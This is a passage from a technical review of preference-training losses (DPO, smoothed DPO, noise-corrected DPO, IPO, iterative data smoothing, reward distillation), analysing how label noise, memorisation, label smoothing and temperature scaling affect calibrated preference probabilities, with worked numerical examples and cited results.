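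The paper then proves that this loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label at every margin m. For example, when 10% of labels are flipped and m = 1, the corrected loss is 0.188 if the recorded label is right and 1.438 if it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313, which is the ordinary loss on the correct label. The same average is 0.413 for plain DPO and 0.493 for smoothed DPO with s = 0.1. At any margin, plain DPO exceeds the ordinary loss on the correct label by 0.1m, and smoothed DPO exceeds it by 0.18m. Because this excess grows with the margin, it moves the optimum as well as raising the loss.

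Chowdhury and colleagues also compare the weight with which each loss raises the margin m of the marked response. In plain DPO this weight is 1 − σ(m). Smoothing subtracts s from it, and the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 here. The corrected weight is therefore always positive, and the margin settles only when votes for the two responses balance. At σ(m) = 0.9, the 82 per cent of votes for A raise A's margin with weight 0.225 and the 18 per cent for B lower it with weight 1.025, so each side contributes 0.1845. If all the recorded votes on a pair agree, as they must when there is only one, the loss keeps raising the margin.

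The correction makes the loss unbiased but more variable. For a given true label, the variance of the corrected loss is ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 0.14m² at a flip rate of 0.1 and 6m² at 0.4. In their theory, noise multiplies the number of labels needed for a given quality by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 at 0.4.

That result comes from a bound on the error with n labels and d trainable parameters, which is of order

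(1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n)

Here γ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have over the allowed range of margins. The bound assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a known flip rate that is the same for every pair, bounded parameters and a log-linear policy. The log-probabilities of such a policy are linear in fixed features of the prompt and response, apart from normalisation, as if developers trained only the last layer of a language model. The bound essentially limits the typical error in the difference between the two log-ratios across the training pairs, so it bears directly on reward confidence. A further result, about the policy's average reward, requires the reference model's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space. For general neural networks the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove.

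### Putting the noise into the prediction

Reward learning used the fourth treatment long before DPO. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Instead of using the Bradley-Terry probability directly, they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Half of all random answers happen to be right, so this is equivalent to a flip rate of 5 per cent, and the predicted chance of a vote for A is

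0.9 × σ(m) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9σ(m)

The predicted probability stays below 0.95, however large the difference in reward. A surprising vote can therefore be explained as a labeling mistake, without a large change in the rewards.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this kind of loss is also biased, because its average over the flips differs from the ordinary loss on correct labels. The bias changes the loss's value but not its minimiser. Work on noisy classification draws the same distinction. *Label Noise* (2023) uses "forward correction" for adding noise to a model's outputs and "backward correction" for removing it from the labels. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) note in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that forward correction gives a biased estimate of the loss on correct labels but keeps the right minimiser. Calibration depends on the minimiser, so this bias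 is no reason to expect wrong probabilities.

The two corrections behave differently on the way to the optimum. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.95 and a labeller votes for B. Plain DPO pushes towards B with weight 0.95, and noise-corrected DPO with weight 1.075. Including the noise in the prediction reduces the weight to 0.27, because under the model's probabilities the vote is probably an error. The smaller weight protects a good model from bad labels but also slows the correction of a model that is confidently wrong.

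### Smoothing at a negative rate

Noise-corrected DPO is equivalent to smoothed DPO with a negative smoothing rate, s = −ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. A flip rate of 0.1 gives a smoothing rate of −0.125 and a target of (1.125, −0.125), while a flip rate of 0.4 gives a target of (3, −2). At a flip rate of 0.1, label errors multiply the difference between the two responses' preference probabilities by 0.8, and smoothing at −0.125 multiplies it by 1.25, which restores the original value.

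Lukasik and colleagues found the same opposition in classification, where smoothing adds a share of the loss on every class and backward correction subtracts it. They expected smoothing to worsen the effect of label noise. But on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with noise added to 20 per cent of the training labels, smoothing raised test accuracy from 70.9 to 71.6 per cent at best, and forward correction raised it to 73.4. They explain the gain from smoothing as shrinkage, a general restraint on the model's weights that makes the model fit wrong labels less closely. Shrinkage helps when data is limited and training is imperfect, but that gives no reason to think the smoothed probabilities are right.

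Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, ask which rate is best. Suppose a rate s* would give the best model if the labels were free of errors. With a flip rate of ε, they prove that the rate which recovers this model is

s = (s* − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

(They use the image-classification convention, in which the rate is twice as large.) If error-free labels need no smoothing, the best rate is the negative one above. If error-free labels would benefit from smoothing of s* = 0.1 and the flip rate is also 0.1, the best rate is zero, because the errors already smooth the labels by that amount. A positive rate makes sense only when the flip rate is below s*.

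Wei and colleagues mostly measure accuracy in their experiments, which again gives little information about probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 20 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy was 85.1 per cent without smoothing and 88.9 per cent with either strongly positive or strongly negative smoothing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 40 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy was 58.4 per cent with negative smoothing, 54.3 per cent with positive smoothing and 48.0 per cent with none. They also show that forward and backward correction amount to negative smoothing when the noise is symmetric. For forward correction, this result is best read as describing the optimum, since its loss has a different shape and levels off on votes that contradict the model.

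A trainer who has already used positive smoothing can undo it when reading the probability. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, point out that the ordinary sigmoid is the wrong readout for a smoothed loss. For preference pairs the consistent one is

(σ(m) − s)/(1 − 2s)

This correction turns 0.756 back into 0.82, and applying it again with the flip rate gives 0.9. It changes only the reported number, so the policy keeps the smaller margins it learned in training. It can also produce impossible values. For example, a σ(m) of 0.95 becomes 1.06. Yamasaki and Tanaka instead propose smoothing the label and the prediction by the same amount, which keeps the ordinary sigmoid valid. In the example, smoothing only the label leads to 0.756, smoothing only the prediction to 0.9, and smoothing both to 0.82.

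They also give a different argument for smoothing. With both sides smoothed, the method uses data less efficiently than ordinary logistic regression when the model can represent the true probabilities, but it is more robust when the model cannot. Because real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, this could be a better reason to smooth than label noise.

Papers on preference training sometimes get the sign in rDPO wrong. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but prints the smoothed loss, which has a plus sign where rDPO has a minus. In the example, the printed formula leads to 0.756 and the original leads to 0.9, so it is unclear which loss produced the paper's "rDPO" results.

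### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

A correction needs a flip rate, which is usually unknown. The table shows the probability each correction converges to when the recorded share is 0.82 and the trainer assumes various flip rates.

| Assumed flip rate | Optimal σ(m) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 0.18 or more | 1 | unlimited |

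Overestimating the error rate distorts the margin more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true rate is 0.10, assuming 0.05 lowers the margin by 0.42, while assuming 0.15 raises it by 0.91. If the assumed rate is 0.18 or higher, no finite margin is optimal, because label errors alone would explain every vote for B.

Tuning does not reliably find the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's dialogue data and chose 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. With unlimited data, all rates below 0.5 that leave a finite optimum rank the responses identically, so accuracy would not help identify the flip rate. With limited data, differences in accuracy reflect other effects. Lukasik and colleagues found that all their methods worked best on the CIFAR datasets at rates far above the true one. Using such a rate to estimate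 preference probabilities would push many of them to 0 or 1.

Lopsided pairs are more informative about the flip rate ε, because annotators cannot agree more than 1 − ε of the time. If they agree only 90 per cent of the time even when one response is plainly absurd, ε is probably about 0.1. This works only if the dataset contains such pairs and the annotators are equally careless with all of them.

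### Flip rates that differ between pairs

The flip rate may well differ between pairs. Suppose the error-free preference is 0.9 for every pair. Half of the pairs are easy to read and have no errors, while the other half are long and technical and have a flip rate of 0.2, so the average rate is 0.1. The recorded shares are 0.9 for the easy pairs and 0.74 for the hard ones, and a correction with ε = 0.1 turns them into 1.0 and 0.8. These average to the correct 0.9, but the margins on easy pairs can grow without limit, and the hard pairs remain underconfident.

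Errors can also favour one direction. If annotators tend to pick the longer response by mistake, they flip votes for short responses more often than votes for long ones, and a correction that assumes a single error rate removes only part of the bias. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a separate error rate for each direction and derives weights that recover the error-free optimum.

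*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip rate, ε, for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, includes label noise in its prediction, as Christiano and colleagues did, but uses a small logistic model to estimate ε from the responses' lengths, their predictability under the language model and the implied rewards. Training alternates between the logistic model and the policy. When the estimated ε exceeds 0.5, the loss reverses the label.

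Xu and colleagues prove that their loss has the same minimiser as DPO on error-free labels, provided the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge to the right values, provided the policy's preference probabilities are right. Neither result shows that the method can recover both when neither is known. For any one pair, q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p is a single equation with two unknowns, the flip rate ε and the true preference probability p. Only the restricted form of the flip model can separate them, and since its inputs include the implied rewards, errors in the policy can make the estimated flip rates wrong.

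Xu and colleagues scored pairs with a logistic model and reversed the label of every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. Each pair's flip rate was therefore in effect either 0 or 1, which is about as far from a uniform rate as possible. With 40 per cent of labels reversed in the UltraFeedback dataset, a one-billion-parameter language model ranked error-free test pairs correctly 51.9 per cent of the time after plain DPO, 53.9 after smoothed DPO, 47.7 after noise-corrected DPO and 70.8 after FA-DPO. Without added errors, noise-corrected DPO was slightly better than plain DPO, at 70.1 against 68.2 per cent. The test favours FA-DPO because its flip model has the same form as the one that produced the errors, although its only inputs were the lengths. The results still show that a uniform correction can be worse than no correction when the errors follow a pattern.

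Sun and colleagues criticize earlier methods for needing to know the flip rate, and their own method doesn't estimate one. It requires a larger lead from pairs that already have a large margin and a smaller lead from close pairs. They show that this approximates label smoothing with a different rate for each pair, higher where the margin is small. The rate depends on the model's current confidence, not on evidence about the annotators. A pair can have a small margin because people disagree or because the model hasn't learned it yet, and the method treats both cases alike.

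### Errors or disagreement?

So far p has meant the probability of a preference without slips, and people can still disagree even when nobody slips. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, separates this variation from slips in its simulated teachers. One setting controls how randomly a teacher chooses when two options have similar rewards, and another reverses the resulting choice with probability ε. The designer of a simulation knows both settings, but real vote shares show only their combined effect.

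If the 18 per cent who voted for B all meant it, plain DPO aims for the right probability, and correcting for a flip rate of 0.1 erases almost half of a real minority. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tries to reduce such mistakes by sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied, so that it does not treat a pair with no clear winner as a labelling error. This helps when each pair has a single label. With many votes per pair, an exact tie is harmless because its lead stays at zero under all four losses. The correction distorts lopsided pairs with a real minority, which the tied category does not cover.

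Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice could separate slips from opinions. If an annotator's preference is stable and their slips are independent, their two answers match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², whichever response they prefer. At a flip rate of ε = 0.05, that is 90.5 per cent. More votes from different people would not separate slips from opinions, because they only measure q more precisely.

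Testing on held-out votes has the same limitation. A correct model that predicts 0.9 for A will look overconfident when A wins only 82 per cent of the recorded votes. Adding the noise back to the prediction corrects for this, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. But a model that predicts 0.82 with an assumed error rate of zero passes the same test.

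## What happens when each pair is labelled only once?

The targets derived so far assume many votes on each pair. Most preference datasets hold only one label per pair, so the recorded share for the response marked as preferred is 100 per cent, whatever the true share. Azar and colleagues point out that even with a few votes, a true preference of 0.8 can easily look unanimous. At that preference, three votes all agree 52 per cent of the time, and five votes all agree 33 per cent of the time.

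A model can still learn the 0.8 preference probability by averaging over similar pairs. If it memorises each label instead, it learns to treat each preference as unanimous, and a language model with billions of parameters can memorise tens of thousands of labels.

### Where each loss stops on a memorised pair

The table covers a single pair with one label, where the model can fit any margin m in favour of the response labelled as preferred. It shows how strongly each loss raises m and where m settles. For IPO, m means τh.

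| Loss | Weight on raising m | Resting point | Probability there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 − σ(m) | none | tends to 1 |
| Smoothed DPO | 1 − σ(m) − s | log((1 − s)/s) | 1 − s |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 1 − σ(m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | none | tends to 1 |
| IPO | proportional to 0.5 − m | 0.5 | 1 (linear readout) |

Plain DPO's weight is positive at every finite margin, so the best margin is infinite and the best probability for the losing response is zero. β should control how far the policy moves from the reference model, but changing it doesn't affect this solution, because an infinite margin divided by β is still infinite. This is the core of Azar and colleagues' overfitting argument. They tested it with three responses and one label for each of the three pairs. DPO gave all the probability to the overall winner at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the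 penalty was strong.

The margins grow without limit only if a single set of rewards can rank every marked winner above its loser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls such labels separable. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three margins must add up to zero, and DPO fits best when each is zero. But a cycle can occur only when responses appear in more than one pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues prove that if no two pairs share a response and each response has its own parameter, every optimum of DPO has infinite margins. They argue that real datasets are closer to this case than they may seem.

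The margin grows slowly under plain DPO. If it starts at zero and each unit of training raises it by the weight in the table, the implied preference probability reaches 0.9 after about 10 units, 0.99 after about 100 and 0.999 after about 1,000. A short run may therefore stop at moderate confidence.

Noise-corrected DPO, by contrast, keeps increasing the margin without limit. At a flip rate of 0.1 its weight never falls below 0.125, so after 100 units of training time the margin is at least 12.5 and the probability at least 0.999996. The loss on the pair equals the ordinary loss minus 0.125m, where m is the margin, so it has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards, but their error bound depends heavily on the cap. It contains a factor 1/γ, which is about 150 if margins can reach 5 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. Putting the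 noise into the prediction also lets the margin grow without limit, but the weight fades to zero, as in plain DPO.

With s = 0.1, smoothed DPO stops at a margin of 2.20 and pulls the margin back if it goes higher. IPO also has a stopping point. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 3.5 billion relative to the reference model, while IPO with τ = 0.1 multiplies them by 148. The correct readout for IPO at its stopping point is a probability of 1. IPO therefore keeps the policy moderate while its reward confidence goes to certainty, whereas smoothed DPO keeps reward confidence moderate but lets the policy become extreme.

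The plain and smoothed losses both depend only on the margin m, so neither determines how likely each response becomes. Fisch and colleagues show that DPO's optima include policies that give almost all their probability to responses outside the dataset, as long as the losers' probability goes to zero and the winners keep some probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, add that once the margin is large, the loss gives no incentive to raise the probability of a winner that has become less likely.

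### One confidence for every training pair

Mitchell's argument for smoothing is correct for a memorised pair, although it counts label errors twice when the model averages over many votes. If one label in ten is wrong, smoothing with s = 0.1 trains the model to exactly the right probability, 0.9.

Smoothing gives every memorised pair the same confidence, however much annotators agreed on it. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of annotators agreed on half of the pairs and 60 per cent agreed on the other half. With one label per pair, the label matches the majority's choice for 90 per cent of the clear pairs and 60 per cent of the doubtful ones, or 75 per cent overall. A model that memorises these labels with s = 0.25 assigns a confidence of 0.75 to all of them. Its average confidence is right, but it has no resolution, because it doesn't distinguish clear pairs from doubtful ones any more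 than the constant forecast does. Reversing the smoothing afterwards cannot restore the differences, because the correction (σ(m) − s)/(1 − 2s) turns every 0.75 into 1.

Even the right average confidence depends on which event is being predicted. A second annotator would agree with the label on 82 per cent of the clear pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52 per cent of the doubtful ones. The average is 67 per cent, so a model calibrated to predict the next vote would need s = 0.33. Commonly used smoothing rates may be too low for either purpose. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, are noise. If so, a model that memorised the labels with s = 0.1 would assign them a probability of 0.90 when the right figure is 0.75 or less.

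*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a limit on how well training can identify doubtful labels. Suppose we know the true preference probability for a pair and must decide from one label whether an error reversed it, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), where m is the true margin. That is 10 per cent for a pair with a 90 per cent majority and 40 per cent for a pair with a 60 per cent majority. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires true margins of about log n. For 60,000 pairs that is 11, which means near-unanimity on every pair. Detection is even harder with a model that has memorised the data, because the paper's method flags labels that contradict the fitted model and there are none.

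### From training pairs to new ones

Confidence is mostly useful on pairs that the model has not seen, and the model can only carry over what those pairs have in common with the training pairs. Suppose that in each of 100 training pairs one response cites a source and the other doesn't, and that 80 labels favour the response with the source. Let the margin for that response be the sum of a shared weight, which applies to every pair of this kind, and a private adjustment, which applies to only one training pair. A new pair of this kind has no private adjustment, so its margin equals the shared weight.

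Gradient descent adjusts the shared weight on every pair but each private adjustment on only one, so the shared weight moves first. Under plain DPO it quickly reaches 1.39, which gives new pairs the correct probability of 0.80. Until then, the 20 dissenting labels limit the shared weight, but as the private adjustments grow to fit those labels, the limit weakens and the shared weight rises again. The probability on new pairs is about 0.82 when the model first fits all 100 labels, 0.90 after four or five times as much training, and 0.97 after nearly forty times as much. Memorising the training labels therefore makes the model overconfident on new pairs too, and stopping early prevents most of this overconfidence.

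Smoothed DPO behaves differently because the private adjustments stop growing. With s = 0.1, the shared weight first settles where σ(m) is 0.74, the target derived earlier for many votes. As the model memorises the labels, every training margin then moves to 2.20 in favour of its label. Gradient descent from zero keeps the shared weight equal to the sum of the private adjustments, because each step changes the shared weight by the sum of the changes to the adjustments. The final shared weight is therefore 2.20 × (80 − 20)/101 = 1.31, which gives a probability of 0.79. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

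| Share of labels favouring the source | Plain DPO, before memorising | Plain DPO, in the limit | Smoothed DPO, before memorising | Smoothed DPO, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Smoothing thus preserves some resolution on new pairs even when it has erased all of it on the training pairs. But the good match at 0.80 is luck, since the final probability would be 0.91 with s = 0.02 and 0.69 with s = 0.2. Once the model has memorised the labels, the smoothing rate mainly scales its confidence up or down, and the best rate depends on how long training lasts as well as on the flip rate. Real networks have many overlapping features, so the direction of these effects should carry over, but the numbers probably won't.

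Im and Li analyse the early part of training directly. They consider a limited number of gradient steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Prompts are points on a sphere in d dimensions, clustered around two directions. One cluster prefers one answer and the other prefers the opposite, and each label is flipped with probability ε. A number γ measures how tightly the clusters hold together. If the two directions are far enough apart and ε is below one half by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N), where N is the number of labels, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most a constant times

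exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

With 512 dimensions, this exponential is 0.00004 at γ = 0.5 and 0.47 at γ = 0.125, so the bound is very strong for tight clusters but weak for loose ones. The bound applies to DPO, IPO and SLiC.

Im and Li's experiments follow the same pattern. They trained Llama models for two passes on statements about a model's own behaviour, reversing up to half of the labels. Accuracy fell less for the behaviour whose positive and negative statements were further apart in the model's internal representation (a distance of 18.3, against 5.1 for the other). The instruction-tuned version separated the statements most widely and was the most robust to reversed labels.

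These results concern only the sign of the margin. A model that ranks nearly every new pair correctly after training on 30 per cent flipped labels might assign its rankings a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Im and Li also leave noise-robust versions of DPO to future work, so their theorem does not compare smoothing with noise correction.

A simpler setting shows how early stopping affects the size of a margin. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give each response its own reward and start them all equal. After one gradient step, the margin between two responses is the learning rate times the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). A response that won 80 of 100 comparisons has 60 net wins, while one that won 8 of 10 has only 6, although both won the same share. The margin therefore depends on the amount of evidence and the length of training as well as the preference.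 Keeping margins small for rarely compared responses is sensible, but early stopping gives calibrated probabilities only if someone chooses the stopping point by checking calibration.

Separate reward models often provide this protection by default. Azar and colleagues note that developers regularise these models, which makes them underfit, so the policy trained on their scores stays closer to the reference policy. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this regularising effect.

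### A separate target for each pair

A more general remedy is to replace the hard label with a probability t for each pair, so that the log loss is lowest at σ(m) = t. Memorising the training pairs then does no harm on those pairs, because the model learns a margin of 0.41 for a doubtful pair with t = 0.6 and 2.20 for a clear one with t = 0.9. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, discussed earlier, used such labels for training.

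The targets must be calibrated to fresh votes, because a model that memorises its targets copies their errors. They must also differ between clear and doubtful pairs, because a constant smoothing rate can produce calibrated targets without separating the two.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several sources of such targets. Developers can average the votes of several annotators, ask an AI judge the same question repeatedly, ask the judge for a numerical score, or use the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible verdicts. When a pair has only one binary label, the paper's method reduces to ordinary DPO and adds no regularisation.

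Even with averaged votes, five out of five gives a target of 1, which brings back the infinite margin. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by setting the target to (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k votes out of n, so five out of five becomes 0.86. These targets are exactly calibrated to the next vote if every true share between 0 and 1 is equally common. A single vote gets a target of 2/3, which is label smoothing with s = 1/3. Smoothing is therefore right for pairs with one vote in such a dataset, but the smoothing rate should fall as votes accumulate.

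Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly measures only how consistently the judge answers. If it gives the same verdict every time on a question that divides people, the target will still be 1. Numerical ratings can at least reveal ties, for which a target of 0.5 is natural. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that about 17 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI ratings, had equal scores. For other pairs, one would need held-out votes to find out what probability a one-point difference in rating corresponds to.

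*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) reports that easy pairs do best with a high β and hard pairs with a low one. With hard labels, varying β this way changes how quickly the policy moves on each pair, but the best margin is still infinite for any positive β.

### Targets from a model

When each pair has only one vote, the extra information has to come from other pairs, through a model. Iterative data smoothing does this during training by moving every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction after each pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues used a step of 0.7 for language models. If the model gives a marked response a probability of 0.6 after the first pass, the label changes from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. A marked response that already has a probability of 0.9 gets a label of 0.93. Each pair therefore has its own smoothing rate, which depends on how well its label fits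 what the model has learned from the rest of the data.

The motivating example for iterative smoothing has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. That single comparison goes the wrong way with probability 0.27, and in that case plain training gives the third response an infinite lead over the best one. With suitable step sizes, iterative smoothing learns the frequent comparison before its label changes much, while the rare comparison's label drifts to one half before its margin moves much. The model's near-even confidence on the rare pair is cautious but not calibrated, because even one comparison is some evidence.

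The result depends on when the procedure stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that its only fixed point is a margin of zero and a label of one half, so if it runs long enough, every preference probability approaches 50 per cent. Their guarantee of accurate probabilities requires that the labels have moved only slightly by the end. A step size of 0.7 violates this condition almost immediately, because after three passes the original label keeps less than 3 per cent of its weight. In practice, Zhu and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint.

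With that safeguard, the method worked well in their tests. They trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on votes simulated from a larger reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while iterative smoothing's log loss on held-out data kept falling. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so this is evidence of better probabilities overall, but it doesn't separate calibration from resolution. The simulated votes also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real votes may not do.

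Reward-model distillation separates the two jobs. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model on the preference data and then train the policy to reproduce its margins, with the loss

(r(A) − r(B) − m)²

where r is the reward model's score and m the policy's margin. The best margin is finite for every pair. The loss is squared, like IPO's, but the ordinary sigmoid remains the right readout, because the policy copies a difference in rewards instead of averaging votes. If the reward model were exactly right and the training pairs covered all possible responses, the result would be the same policy that reinforcement learning aims for.

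Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that this still requires learning a reliable reward model from noisy preferences. They address this by training several reward models and adding a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. Their experiments measured the quality of the resulting summaries, not the accuracy of the probabilities.

Distillation can leave the policy poorly calibrated if the teacher has memorised its training labels. Such a teacher would assign near-certain probabilities to its training pairs, so reusing those pairs for distillation, which Fisch and colleagues suggest as a natural choice, would give the policy the same near-certainty as DPO. Distillation needs no labels, so the policy can instead learn from new pairs. Alternatively, developers could split the dataset, train one teacher on each half and use it to score the other half. They could then compare the teachers'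 probabilities with the held-out votes to see whether the probabilities need correcting before the policy learns from them.

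## What has label smoothing done to calibration in other models?

Label smoothing has been studied for longer in image classifiers and translation systems than in preference training. Researchers in those fields also compared it with temperature scaling, another calibration method that developers can apply just as easily to a preference model. From here on, ECE figures are in percentage points, so an ECE of 0.07 appears as 7.

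### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. Most of their models had an ECE between 4 and 10 per cent, and a 110-layer network reached 16.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. In one training run, log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 per cent. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, as happens with plain DPO on a memorised pair.

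Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits, the scores behind its probabilities, by a single number T, without changing the network itself. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and a T below 1 makes them more extreme, but their order stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 on CIFAR-100, and from 6.6 to 1.8 on a two-class task of judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A more flexible method that fits a matrix instead of one number overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5.

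For a preference pair with margin m, the scaled probability is σ(m/T). Platt scaling, an older two-class method, also adds an offset to the margin, but for pairs the offset must be zero. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the margin and should change the probability from p to 1 − p, which would not happen with a nonzero offset. In a DPO model, dividing the margin by T is equivalent to computing the probabilities with β/T instead of β, and it leaves the policy unchanged.

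### Smoothed networks after rescaling

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that smoothing during training could achieve much of the reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) that temperature scaling does. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 15.0 for a plain network, 2.4 with smoothing and 2.1 with temperature scaling. On ImageNet the figures were 7.1, 3.5 and 2.2, and for next-word prediction in English-to-German translation they were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.8.

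Smoothing improved the translation model's ECE and its translations, but the smoothed model had a worse log loss than the unsmoothed one at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried. The smoothed model may therefore have lost resolution.

These ECE figures compare a smoothed network with a temperature-adjusted plain network. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) adjusted the temperature of both networks in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*.

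| Dataset | Plain | Smoothed | Plain, rescaled | Smoothed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 20.82 | 5.85 | 3.11 | 5.22 |

Smoothing gave lower ECE on all four datasets before rescaling and higher ECE on all four afterwards, although the difference on CIFAR-100 is negligible. The comparison before rescaling is biased towards smoothing, because Wang, Feng and Zhang chose the smoothing rate that did best on the test data. The best rate varied from 0.01 to 0.09 between datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it fell as they added training images.

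Two other studies found that label smoothing did not improve calibration once the classifiers were rescaled. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images. Smoothed classifiers had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) before temperature scaling, but after temperature scaling on clean images, classifiers trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. The paper recommends training without smoothing and rescaling afterwards. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) found that, after rescaling, a CIFAR-10 network trained without smoothing was calibrated as well as or better than a smoothed one.

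Wang, Feng and Zhang attribute the reversal to lost information. They recorded how early in training the network began to classify each training image correctly and kept doing so, a rough measure of how easy the image is. In plain networks, the highest logit varied widely between images and partly reflected this difficulty. In smoothed networks, it fell in a narrow range that made easy and hard images difficult to tell apart. A temperature can stretch that range but can't restore the images' order by difficulty. The memorised preference pairs described earlier are an extreme case, because smoothing gives all of them a confidence of 1 − s.

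Müller and colleagues also found that label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher when another network is trained on its outputs. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with dropout, another form of regularisation (0.59 against 0.67 per cent), but its student made more (0.91 against 0.74 per cent). Distilling a smoothed reward model into a policy may carry the same risk.

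### How the two methods change a probability

The trainer guesses the smoothing rate before seeing any results, and a positive rate always lowers the loss's target confidence. Temperature scaling is fitted to held-out outcomes, so it can raise confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The two methods also bend probabilities differently. If a share q of many voters prefers response A, smoothing moves the optimum from q to s + (1 − 2s)q, which is a straight line from s to 1 − s. Scaling moves it to σ(log(q/(1 − q))/T), a curve that still runs all the way from 0 to 1. The table applies both to a model that would otherwise be exactly right, with T chosen so that they agree at 0.8. (Held-out votes would give T = 1 for such a model, and scaling would change nothing.)

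| Share preferring A | Smoothing, s = 0.1 | Scaling, T = 1.33 | Smoothing, then scaling with T = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Smoothing and scaling have nearly the same effect on closely split pairs and differ most on near-unanimous ones. With smoothing at 0.1, a 95 per cent majority and a 99.9 per cent majority end up only four percentage points apart.

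The last column shows that one temperature can't undo smoothing even when the model has lost no information. If T is set correctly for the 0.8 pairs, the model is slightly overconfident on close pairs and underconfident on lopsided ones. Wang, Feng and Zhang likewise found that their smoothed networks remained overconfident on uncertain images after rescaling. Some of smoothing's disadvantage may therefore come from using the wrong readout, and the linear correction given earlier would remove that part.

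Their results with histogram binning fit this reading. Binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, so it can correct a curve of any shape. On CIFAR-10 it brought the ECE to 0.94 for the smoothed network and 0.74 for the plain one, a much smaller gap than after temperature scaling. But binning can also give a low ECE to a model with little resolution, so we can't infer from the smaller gap how much information smoothing destroyed.

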